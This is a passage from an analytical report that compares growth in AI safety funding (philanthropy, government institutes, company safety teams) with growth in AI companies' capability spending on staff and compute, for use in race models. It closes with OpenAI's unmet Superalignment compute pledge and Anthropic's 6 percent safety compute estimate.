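The earliest series comes from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a review from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and many early funders of AI safety came from it. The review adds up the budgets of organisations that aimed to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, counting only an estimated fraction of the budget where this was just part of an organisation's work. It counts money in the year the work happened. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, awarded a round of safety grants in 2015, but the review assumes that recipients spent nothing that year, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later.

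The totals are $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, which is average growth of 94 percent a year. McAleese later quoted the 2017 total as about $9 million, but the review gives $10.5 million and describes its 2017 data as "a very loose guess".

The next estimate was $40 million for 2019, in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). Most of that money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. 80,000 Hours averaged the AI grants in the foundation's public database over 2017 to 2019, because a single grant often covered three years or more. It guessed that smaller donors gave $30 million a year to long-term causes and movement building together, and assigned part of that to AI by impression. Because the 2019 figure is an average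 that already contains the grants of 2017, the apparent growth of 95 percent a year from $10.5 million in 2017 is unreliable. The philosopher Toby Ord put spending in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million, a range that conveys the uncertainty better.

McAleese's 2023 overview of funding, updated in January 2025, uses grant databases to total AI safety grants fund by fund, leaving out work on fairness, privacy, jobs and disinformation. It counts each grant in full in the year it was awarded. The largest entries for 2023 are $46 million from Open Philanthropy and about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the investor Jaan Tallinn's money. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $4.3 million, assuming two thirds of its grants were for AI safety.

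McAleese counts $111.2 million in safety funding for 2024: $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $10 million from the US National Science Foundation, $9.9 million from a grant programme at OpenAI and $14.5 million from all other funders. A reader who estimated the 2024 total in advance got $189 million. Nearly all of the difference comes from three items. The reader included $30 million of company spending and $20 million for a British government taskforce, both absent from McAleese's total, and expected $30 million from the Future of Life Institute, for which McAleese later recorded $5 million.

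### Guessing what companies and universities spend

Companies don't publish their safety budgets, so in 2023 McAleese estimated what it would cost to run their safety teams as independent non-profits. McAleese multiplied a guess at each team's size by a guess at the median salary, then doubled the result to cover taxes, offices, computing and other costs. The doubling is a rule of thumb based on the tax returns of two non-profits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research.

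| Company | Guessed safety team | Cost per person | Cost at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $400,000 | $5 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $600,000 | $7.5 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $600,000 | $15 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $300,000 | $3 million |

The midpoints add up to $30.5 million for 60 people. McAleese's own calculation, which allowed for the whole of each range, gave $32 million, with a range from $19 million to $54 million. (Anthropic's cost per person should be $720,000 if the rule is to double the guessed salary of $360,000, which would add $3 million.)

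The result depends heavily on the headcounts, which differ widely. At the same average cost of about $510,000 per person, McAleese's later count of 85 safety researchers at the three largest companies implies $43 million a year, and Olson's count of 373 safety staff implies $190 million. Pay has also risen. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) mentions that safety staff at big AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year. If Olson's 373 cost $2 million each, the total would be about $750 million, more than philanthropists gave in 2025. None of these figures includes much of the cost of the computing power the teams use.

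The university figure is even less reliable. McAleese's estimates range from $220,000 to $64 million a year. The best guess is about $1 million in a normal year and $11 million in 2023, when the National Science Foundation opened a programme for safety research. A million dollars would pay for perhaps ten or fifteen doctoral students. Most recent conference papers on safety come from authors with no visible link to a safety organisation or funder, so the best guess is probably much too low.

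### The jump after 2024

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, when its AI grants were growing quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

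Few people expected this, even inside the foundation. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the March 2026 letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time creating new organisations instead of enlarging grants to existing ones.

What counts as safety spending affects these totals as much as growth does. Coefficient Giving's spending for 2024 is $46 million if we count only its technical safety programme, $63.6 million in McAleese's tally, and $168 million if we include security and fieldbuilding. By Coefficient's figures, the narrowest total rose 241 percent between 2024 and 2025, to $157 million, while the broadest rose 109 percent. Comparing McAleese's 2024 figure with Coefficient's broad 2025 figure would give an increase of 452 percent.

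Other funders have increased their giving too. The table gives rough figures, in millions of dollars, for nine funders with an estimate for both years. The 2026 figures date from the middle of the year and combine announced plans with extrapolation.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
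| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 541 | 1,780 |

Coefficient's $400 million exceeds the foundation's own $351 million because it includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, and its $350 million is double the rise in its published running total over the first half of 2026. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports over $50 million directed in 2025, but even that figure includes grants on nuclear weapons as well as AI.

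The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is harder to classify. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Only model safety clearly counts as safety effort. If model safety gets a quarter of the expected $250 million and only that share is counted, the total for 2026 falls to about $1.59 billion and growth since 2025 falls from 229 to 194 percent.

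People who own shares in AI companies may later give much larger sums. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Berger, Coefficient Giving's CEO, told Smith that donors who spend a tenth of that each year would give roughly $40 billion annually across all causes. If 5 percent went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, more than all the AI safety grants expected in 2026.

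Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that the $40 billion is a projection, and that this funding makes independent scrutiny of AI companies depend on their valuations. When AI shares rise, companies can raise more for capability work and donors have more to give to safety, and a crash would reduce both kinds of funding. A race model that treats the two as growing independently will miss this link.

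### Government institutes

Government budgets have hardly shared in this growth. The British science ministry, DSIT, gave the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. In cash terms, that is a 9 percent cut followed by no growth. At roughly $80 million a year, Britain would still outspend every funder in the table except Coefficient, Longview, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic.

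The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is smaller, and sources disagree about its present budget. Congress allocated it $10 million for 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Its parent agency, NIST, reports a budget of $11 million and plans $28 million for 2027. The think tank IFP puts the current operating budget at $15 million and the need at no less than $84 million. NIST's plan would be a one-year increase of 180, 155 or 87 percent, depending on which starting figure is right. NIST says the increase is meant to speed up innovation, widen adoption of American AI and secure dominance over foreign competitors. CAISI tests models for dangerous abilities, but counting the whole $17 million increase in NIST's figures as safety effort would be a mistake.

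### Growth rates and the weight of one donor

The choice of years and sources produces almost any growth rate.

| Window | Growth per year | What is compared |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | 94% | Money spent, one review |
| 2014–2024 | 51% | Money spent, then grants awarded |
| 2019–2024 | 23% | Grants, two different compilers |
| 2023–2024 | 1% | McAleese's figures for the same three funds |
| 2024–2025 | 387% | $111.2 million against $541 million |
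| 2024–2025 | 113% | The same four funders in both years |
| 2025–2026 | 229% | The nine funders; 2026 partly forecast |

The two rows for 2024 to 2025 show how much a longer list of funders can add to the growth rate. The 387 percent compares McAleese's total with a nine-funder total that uses a wider definition and includes several funders McAleese left out. Counting only Coefficient (by its own broad figures), Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund in both years gives a rise of 113 percent, from about $213 million to $452 million. This figure is much more credible, though Longview's share of the 2024 total is only an upper estimate.

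The three funds together gave about $80 million in both 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy's grants rose by 38 percent, but the total stayed flat because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants fell from about $30 million to $13.2 million.

Two earlier episodes were more extreme. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, which McAleese leaves out of the yearly totals. Including it would make the 2021 total larger than the 2025 total, so funding would appear to fall between those years. Between February and August 2022, the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $32 million to AI safety. FTX went bankrupt that November, and many grantees who had received money in the preceding few months had to return it.

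The growth rate from 2025 to 2026 depends on three organisations. Without Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, it falls from 229 to 145 percent. If we leave out Coefficient instead, it rises to 453 percent, because the rest of the field started from only $141 million. A race model that compounds one of these rates for a decade extrapolates from the plans of a few wealthy families and one company's foundation.

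### Promised and spent

Nearly all recent figures count money when it is committed, which can be years before the work is done. In 2026, Coefficient Giving announced grants of more than $70 million to Redwood Research over two years and $68 million to the research group Epoch AI over three. Together these add more than $138 million to the 2026 total but only about $58 million to the two organisations' combined budget in a typical year. The largest grant it announced in 2026, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that first has to hire people.

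Suppose recipients spend each year's awards in three equal annual parts, starting in the year of the award, and Coefficient commits exactly $1 billion in 2026. Spending in 2026 is then a third of the combined commitments of 2024, 2025 and 2026, or $506 million. If commitments stay at $1 billion a year, spending still grows by 55 percent in 2027 and 28 percent in 2028. Commitments therefore overstate what safety research receives during a boom, and understate the growth in spending just afterwards.

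Growth in actual spending from 2025 to 2026 depends on how much Coefficient committed in 2023. If it committed between $50 million and $168 million, spending on the same schedule grew by 121 to 167 percent, compared with 185 percent for commitments. If commitments grew at a steady rate, the lag would lower the level of spending but not its growth rate, so the 2017 review's careful dating matters most when the growth rate of commitments changes, as it did here.

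### Money counted twice, missed or spent on elections

Some of the money passes through several organisations, so adding up their budgets can count it more than once. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, runs a grant programme for academics that is supported by a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy, according to its *Grantmaking* page. A list that includes the foundation, FAR.AI's programme and the professors' research budgets would count the $12 million three times, as $36 million. McAleese removed one such overlap by subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made up about 40 percent of that fund's income in 2022. Another may remain in the 2024 total, since $5 million of the National Science Foundation's $20 million programme came from Open Philanthropy.

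Double counting affects a growth rate only when the share of money counted twice changes. If that share rises from 5 to 25 percent over two years, the measured total grows about 9 percent a year faster than the real one. Such a rise is plausible. Lightcone Commons, new in 2026, draws money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, all of whom also appear elsewhere in the accounts. Coefficient now also directs other donors' money, more than $200 million in 2025 across all its causes, and those donors might report the same gifts.

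Unpublished grants make the total too low. Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months but offers its spending report only to people considering a donation of more than $100,000. Coefficient also makes grants that it doesn't publish, so its $400 million figure for 2025 is a minimum for the programmes it covers. Outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished share is growing.

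Some safety money buys no research. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on American political races in the 2026 election cycle by mid-October. That exceeds the figure 80,000 Hours gives for all AI safety funding in 2019. If the candidates win and pass laws, the money might slow capability work or lower the hazard rate directly. A race model should represent that effect separately, because campaign spending adds nothing to the stock of safety knowledge. Campaign spending also follows the electoral calendar, so counting it as safety effort would make that effort appear to grow before each election and fall afterward.

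### Why money can grow faster than research

Even a perfect record of spending would leave out what the money buys. If the cost of employing a researcher for a year rises at a rate w, then

growth in researchers = (1 + growth in spending) / (1 + w) − 1

The 2017 review assumed $300,000 per company researcher in its estimates up to 2016, and McAleese's 2023 figures average about $510,000, an increase of roughly 8 percent a year. After adjusting for that increase, the 23 percent annual growth in spending from 2019 to 2024 becomes 14 percent annual growth in the number of researchers. This correction is rough because the two figures cover different companies and include different amounts of computing.

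Researchers who change employers can distort the total much more. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* notes that a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI could become about ten times as expensive without becoming ten times as productive. If one in ten researchers in a field made such a move, the field's spending would rise by 90 percent even if nobody joined. Several prominent safety researchers did move from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI at the time, so the 94 percent growth in spending from 2014 to 2016 probably overstates how much the amount of research grew.

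A scarcity of researchers makes the problem worse, because some of the extra money raises pay instead of headcount. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in pay attracts ε percent more qualified people, and that all the money goes on pay. Spending is pay times headcount, so headcount rises in proportion to spending raised to the power ε/(1 + ε). If ε = 0.5, tripling spending adds 44 percent more researchers and roughly doubles everyone's pay. If ε = 2, it adds 108 percent more researchers. Nobody has measured ε for safety research, but it should be low over one year, since training a researcher takes longer than that, and higher over five.

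Coefficient Giving writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that it encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries and more computing power. If the safety workforce grew by about 40 percent in 2026, as the number of new fellowship graduates suggests it might have, while grants grew by 229 percent, then grant money per researcher rose to 2.3 times its previous level. Some of that increase hasn't been spent yet, some will buy computing power, which is a research input that a headcount misses, and the rest is higher pay. We can't separate the three using public data.

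Grantmakers are also scarce. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that there are 30 to 60 worldwide. If their number stayed the same, each would have to place between $30 million and $59 million in 2026. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that finding founders for new organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. Larger grants to established groups move more money quickly, and most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026. But a group whose budget suddenly doubles may need a year or two before it can use the money well.

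Salary inflation distorts a race model less if the model measures both sides in dollars. If pay rises equally for safety and capability researchers, it cancels out of the ratio. But safety non-profits pay less than AI companies, and Berger expects Coefficient to help its grantees narrow the difference. Suppose spending on researchers grows by 50 percent on both sides, while pay rises by 30 percent in safety and 10 percent in capability work. The growth gap is zero in dollars, but the number of researchers grows by 15 percent in safety and 36 percent in capability work, a gap of minus 21 percentage points.

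## Measuring capability effort from staff, company accounts and computing power

Nobody has compiled a list of capability researchers comparable to McAleese's list of safety researchers. Most capability researchers work for a few large companies, so estimates of capability effort start from those companies' staff, spending and computing power. Capability effort grows by about a third a year if we count papers, but it about quadruples each year if we use Anthropic's compute bill.

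### Staff and papers

The often-repeated figure of 30 to 40 percent annual growth in the capability workforce comes from a reader's comment under McAleese's 2025 post. The reader cited OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 four years later, more than threefold growth at Anthropic and DeepMind, the entry of new companies, and a doubling every two years in the number of machine-learning papers published annually. On these figures, OpenAI's workforce grew by 78 percent a year and the number of papers by 41 percent. More than tripling in four years means that Anthropic and DeepMind grew by at least 32 percent a year. The 30 to 40 percent range is close to the growth in papers and the minimum for Anthropic and DeepMind, but well below OpenAI's growth.

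*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a 2025 analysis on LessWrong, fits growth trends to headcounts mostly from market-research firms such as PitchBook.

| Company | Staff in 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7,400 | 100% |
| Anthropic | 2,300 | 140% |
| DeepMind | 6,700 | 40% |
| All three | 16,400 | 74% |

Only DeepMind grew as slowly as the often-repeated figure suggests.

The staff numbers are probably too high. Market-research firms don't publish their methods, and Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the larger counts for that company. Olson's column gave a total of just over 11,000 employees in March 2026 for the same three companies plus xAI. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*, which draws on media reports, showed OpenAI and Anthropic with far fewer staff than DeepMind, while the table shows OpenAI with more.

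The growth rates depend less on the source. By Epoch AI's counts, OpenAI's staff grew by 70 percent a year and Anthropic's by 200 percent. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* uses those rates to make projections, which imply that OpenAI had about 2,800 employees in 2025 and Anthropic about 1,900. In both sets of data, the two companies' combined staff roughly doubled in a year. Dates add some further error because some headcounts come with a year but no month, and the choice of month can change a company's growth rate by 40 percentage points.

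All these numbers include salespeople, lawyers, support staff and people who build products, so they overstate the number of researchers. They also overstate its growth if companies hire faster for those other jobs. To illustrate with invented shares, suppose that researchers made up 70 percent of OpenAI's 300 employees in 2021 and 35 percent of its 3,000 in 2025. The number of researchers would then have grown from 210 to 1,050, or 50 percent a year, while total staff grew 78 percent a year. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled data on four AI companies for 2014 to 2024. Their headcounts didn't separate research and engineering from operations and product staff, so they had to assume that the proportion stayed constant. That seems unlikely for OpenAI, which went from a research laboratory to a business with about a billion users.

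Paper counts give a slower growth rate. The number of papers accepted at the three leading machine-learning conferences grew by 35 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, or 32 percent without the safety papers. ETO's much larger database shows AI research as a whole growing at a similar pace. But companies have commercial reasons not to publish their best training methods, so paper counts are a better measure of effort at universities than at the companies with the most capable models.

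Growth of 30 to 40 percent a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for machine-learning research, broadly defined. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses a similarly broad measure of labour, the number of people employed in all occupations relevant to AI research. The 30 to 40 percent estimate is too low for a race model of the leading companies. Their research staff probably grows by 50 to 100 percent a year, since their total staff grows by 74 to 100 percent and researchers are likely a shrinking share of it. None of these counts includes the research that AI systems now do.

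### What the accounts show

Company accounts can separate the cost of research from the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI had to reconstruct this split for Anthropic in 2025 from press reports. In December 2025, Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, which implies costs of $9.7 billion. Reported model training costs were $4.1 billion, all of which Epoch treats as research compute. The reported gross margin was 40 percent, so serving customers must have cost the other 60 percent of revenue, or $2.7 billion. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

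Epoch made the same breakdown for two Chinese companies, Minimax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | Minimax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Compute for customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
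| Staff and everything else | $2.9 billion (30%) | $134 million (43%) | $120 million (38%) |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Research compute is the largest item at all three. The Anthropic column is the least reliable, because the expected loss came from a projection that press reports called optimistic, and any error in the other numbers carries into the remainder. If the gross margin was really 50 percent, for example, compute for customers cost $2.25 billion and the remainder was $3.35 billion.

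Capability effort in dollars is spending on research compute and researchers, minus the share of each that goes to safety. Without subtracting safety work, Anthropic's figure for 2025 is between $4.1 billion and $7 billion, depending on how much of the $2.9 billion was spent on researchers. Counting staff therefore leaves out more than half of the company's research spending, including compute, which grows fastest.

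Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it offers shares to the public, provided better evidence in October 2026. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

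Just over half of the half-year bill would be about $4.5 billion, more than Anthropic spent on research compute in all of 2025. If all the spending that didn't go to serving customers went to research, the figure was at least $6 billion. Measured from the average rate in 2025, research compute spending was growing about 2.8-fold a year in the first case and 4.2-fold in the second. This comparison combines figures from a press report and a regulatory filing, and their definitions of research compute may differ.

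The share of compute spending that goes to research can rise or fall. At Anthropic it seems to have risen from 60 percent in 2025 to perhaps two thirds or more in the first half of 2026, even though revenue in those six months was 3.6 times that of all of 2025. At OpenAI it fell between 2024 and 2025, when the company divided its compute about evenly between research and customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

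Such a shift can make the total a poor measure of growth in research. OpenAI's cloud bill rose 140 percent, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. If research took 70 percent of the 2024 bill (an illustrative share), OpenAI's spending on research compute rose 71 percent, from $4.8 billion to $8.2 billion.

The most quoted number from Anthropic's filing shouldn't be used in a race model, because it is a total of commitments, and spending can follow a commitment by years, as it can with grants. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company had committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure. The largest part, $417 billion, covers contracts lasting from one to twenty years. Spread evenly, that part would be $83 billion a year over five years, or $21 billion a year over twenty.

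### From dollars to operations

Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You's November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

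The fourfold rate is an average, and growth varied widely from year to year. Anthropic's bill grew almost sixfold between 2023 and 2024, to $2.5 billion, and then 2.7-fold, to $6.8 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, the bill ran at nearly six times its average rate for 2025, equivalent to almost fivefold growth a year. Someone who fitted a trend at the end of 2025 would have expected growth to slow.

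Dollars are a poor unit for compute because the same dollar buys more operations as chips improve. The relation is

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar

where each growth figure is a yearly multiple. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical improvement in chips' cost-effectiveness at about 30 percent a year. With that figure, fourfold growth in spending gives 5.2-fold growth in computing power, and threefold growth gives 3.9-fold.

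To estimate the actual number of chips a company uses, someone has to know what it pays for them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out the steps for Anthropic at the end of 2024:

1. Start from the reported totals of $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025.
2. Draw a growth curve through the two totals and read off the rate of spending on the last day of 2024. This gives $3.58 billion a year, above the 2024 total because spending rose throughout the year.
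3. Divide by the 8,760 hours in a year and by an estimated price of $1.95 for an hour's use of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Anthropic then had the equivalent of about 209,000 H100s.

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion simple (8-bit) operations a second, so 209,000 of them running constantly at full speed would perform about 1.3 × 10^28 operations a year. Real chips spend much of their time below full speed. Epoch puts the number of H100 equivalents between 145,000 and 298,000, with the uncertainty coming mainly from the price and the timing of spending within the year.

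Epoch has a second method for OpenAI, which has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch uses Nvidia's sales in each period to work out which chips that power could run. The two methods nearly agree for the end of 2025, at 1.74 million H100 equivalents from power and 1.64 million from spending. For the end of 2024, power gives 384,000 and spending gives 506,000. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 4.5-fold during 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method. Epoch prefers the power figures because they need fewer assumptions.

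The usual gain from better chips may not hold every year. Epoch noted in May 2026 that the price of renting a chip for an hour had risen by about 30 percent that year, as Anthropic and OpenAI competed for scarce capacity. If a company paid 30 percent more for all its compute and got no better chips, fourfold growth in spending would buy only 3.1 times as many operations. Long-term contracts protect companies from much of the increase, and new chips offset some of it, so Anthropic's growth factor for 2026 probably lies between 3.1 and 5.2, a wide range that grows wider with each year a model compounds it.

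The measured growth of computing power also depends on the type of operation counted. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips are better suited to running agents than their basic speed suggests. A model that represents experiments and large training runs can use 8-bit operations, but that unit would understate the growth of research input if most of it comes from AI agents.

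Compute totals are also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's compute bill includes what Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run its models for their own customers. Before 2026, OpenAI neither paid for nor counted the equivalent compute at Microsoft. Epoch estimates that including or excluding this compute changes a company's total by 10 to 25 percent. Epoch also has to guess how much of Google's compute DeepMind receives, and its range for the end of 2025 is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

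### Which total belongs in a model

The input I in the research equation should include research compute and research staff, but not the compute used to answer customers' questions, because counting it would make a jump in sales look like a jump in research. Customers' payments do finance the next year's research, but a model should represent this as a link from revenue to later research input.

Staff and compute grow at such different rates that we also need a rule for combining them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

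labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If research staff grows by 50 percent in a year and research compute triples, the formula gives a combined input that grows by a factor of 1.25 × 1.64, or about 2.05. This is growth of about 105 percent, compared with 50 percent using staff alone and 200 percent using compute alone.

The formula assumes that more of one input can partly make up for a shortage of the other, but the evidence on this is contradictory. Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily AI companies substitute staff for compute, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They found the two easy to substitute when they measured compute in operations, but almost impossible to substitute when they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. On the second measure, a company whose research compute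 and largest model both quadruple can run no more of these experiments than before, so its research input hardly grows despite the extra compute.

Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. They had no yearly data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed. By that ratio, experiments made up only a quarter of OpenAI's combined spending on experiments and training in 2024, whereas Epoch estimates more than half.

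In the models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), compute for experiments helps researchers discover better training methods, and compute for training turns those methods into a more capable system. A single total for research compute therefore can't show whether a company has put more into discovery or built a larger model with the methods it already had. Cunningham and colleagues say that one of the biggest gaps companies could fill by publishing data is how they split research spending between people, data and the different uses of compute.

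A company's total spending suits models in which a firm divides a fixed pool of resources, such as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of the contest between speed and safety. Gan's allocation model needs a company's total compute, including what serves customers, because its shares are fractions of that total. Industry-wide investment suits models of how much of a whole economy's output goes into AI.

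The last of these totals is far larger than the others. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) forecast that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, and Epoch estimates that their investment grows about 70 percent a year, which implies roughly $410 billion in 2025. The table compares this 2025 figure with the company totals for the same year. The fourth row includes half of OpenAI's compute bill.

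| Total | Size in 2025 | Multiple of the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research compute | $4.1 billion | 1 |
| Anthropic's compute | $6.8 billion | 1.7 |
| All of Anthropic's spending | $9.7 billion | 2.4 |
| Research compute at Anthropic and OpenAI | $12 billion | 3 |
| All compute at Anthropic and OpenAI | $23 billion | 6 |
| Investment by the largest cloud companies | $410 billion | 100 |

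The estimate of capability effort rises by two orders of magnitude when it counts industry-wide investment instead of one company's research compute. Industry-wide investment is also 33 times as large as the research compute of both companies combined. The $541 million that nine funders gave to safety in 2025 equals 4.4 percent of the two companies' research compute but only 0.13 percent of the cloud companies' investment.

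The investment figure overstates capability effort. Some of the money pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, as Axios points out, and much of the equipment runs advertising systems or other companies' software. Epoch estimates that the five leading AI developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Investment also buys equipment that lasts for years, whereas a year's cloud bill covers only that year's use. If equipment lasts five years and investment has been growing by 70 percent a year, the equipment used up in a year is worth about 45 percent of that year's investment, or roughly $185 billion for 2025. Adding the cloud bills to the investment would count some chips twice, because the rent that Anthropic and OpenAI pay helps cover the cost of those chips.

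The smaller totals have grown faster than the larger ones. Industry investment grows by about 70 percent a year in dollars. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity of AI chips sold each quarter, measured in operations, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined spending on compute also grew 2.5-fold between 2024 and 2025, but that is in dollars, so the growth in operations was faster. Over five years, growth of 35 percent a year, the rate for conference papers, multiplies effort by 4.5. Growth of 74 percent a year, the rate for staff at three companies, multiplies it by 16, and fourfold annual growth, the rate for Anthropic's spending on compute, multiplies it by 1,024.

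Growth of that last kind can't continue for a decade, because the companies would run out of chips to rent. In an example from Epoch, the two leaders start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the world's supply of compute, and keeping up fourfold growth would require industry investment, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually. A ten-year race model therefore needs capability compute growth to slow over time, from the companies' own rate toward the industry's.

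## How AI companies divide computing power between safety and capability

Part of every AI company's research compute goes to safety work, and a race model has to count that part as safety effort instead of capability effort. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have given figures for it. In 2023, OpenAI promised its safety researchers 20 percent of a fixed amount of compute, but it seems not to have delivered it. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute during one week of July 2026.

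### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team under Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to aligning superintelligence over the next four years.

The words "to date" limit the promise to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, however much it acquired later. Measured by data-centre power, a fifth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023 would have been 7 percent of its capacity a year later and 2 percent at the end of 2025. The promise may have been larger, since "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

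The four-year term is ambiguous too. OpenAI could have meant a fifth of its mid-2023 capacity in each of the four years, or a fifth of one year's capacity spread over all four, which would average 5 percent a year.

In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received close to the promised 20 percent of compute and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into the four-year term.

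These accounts come from unnamed sources and from someone who had just quit in protest, but they agree. None of them includes a figure for the computing power the team received. The 20 percent therefore can't serve as a safety share in a race model, and OpenAI's real share in 2023 and 2024 is unknown. Even an exact figure for Superalignment would be a minimum for the company's safety share, because other teams also worked on safety.

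### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic released its estimate on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside measures of how much research its AI system Claude does and how well people oversee its AI agents. Amodei had called for slower development days before. Anthropic says it tracks compute because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and so could help enforce a slowdown (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

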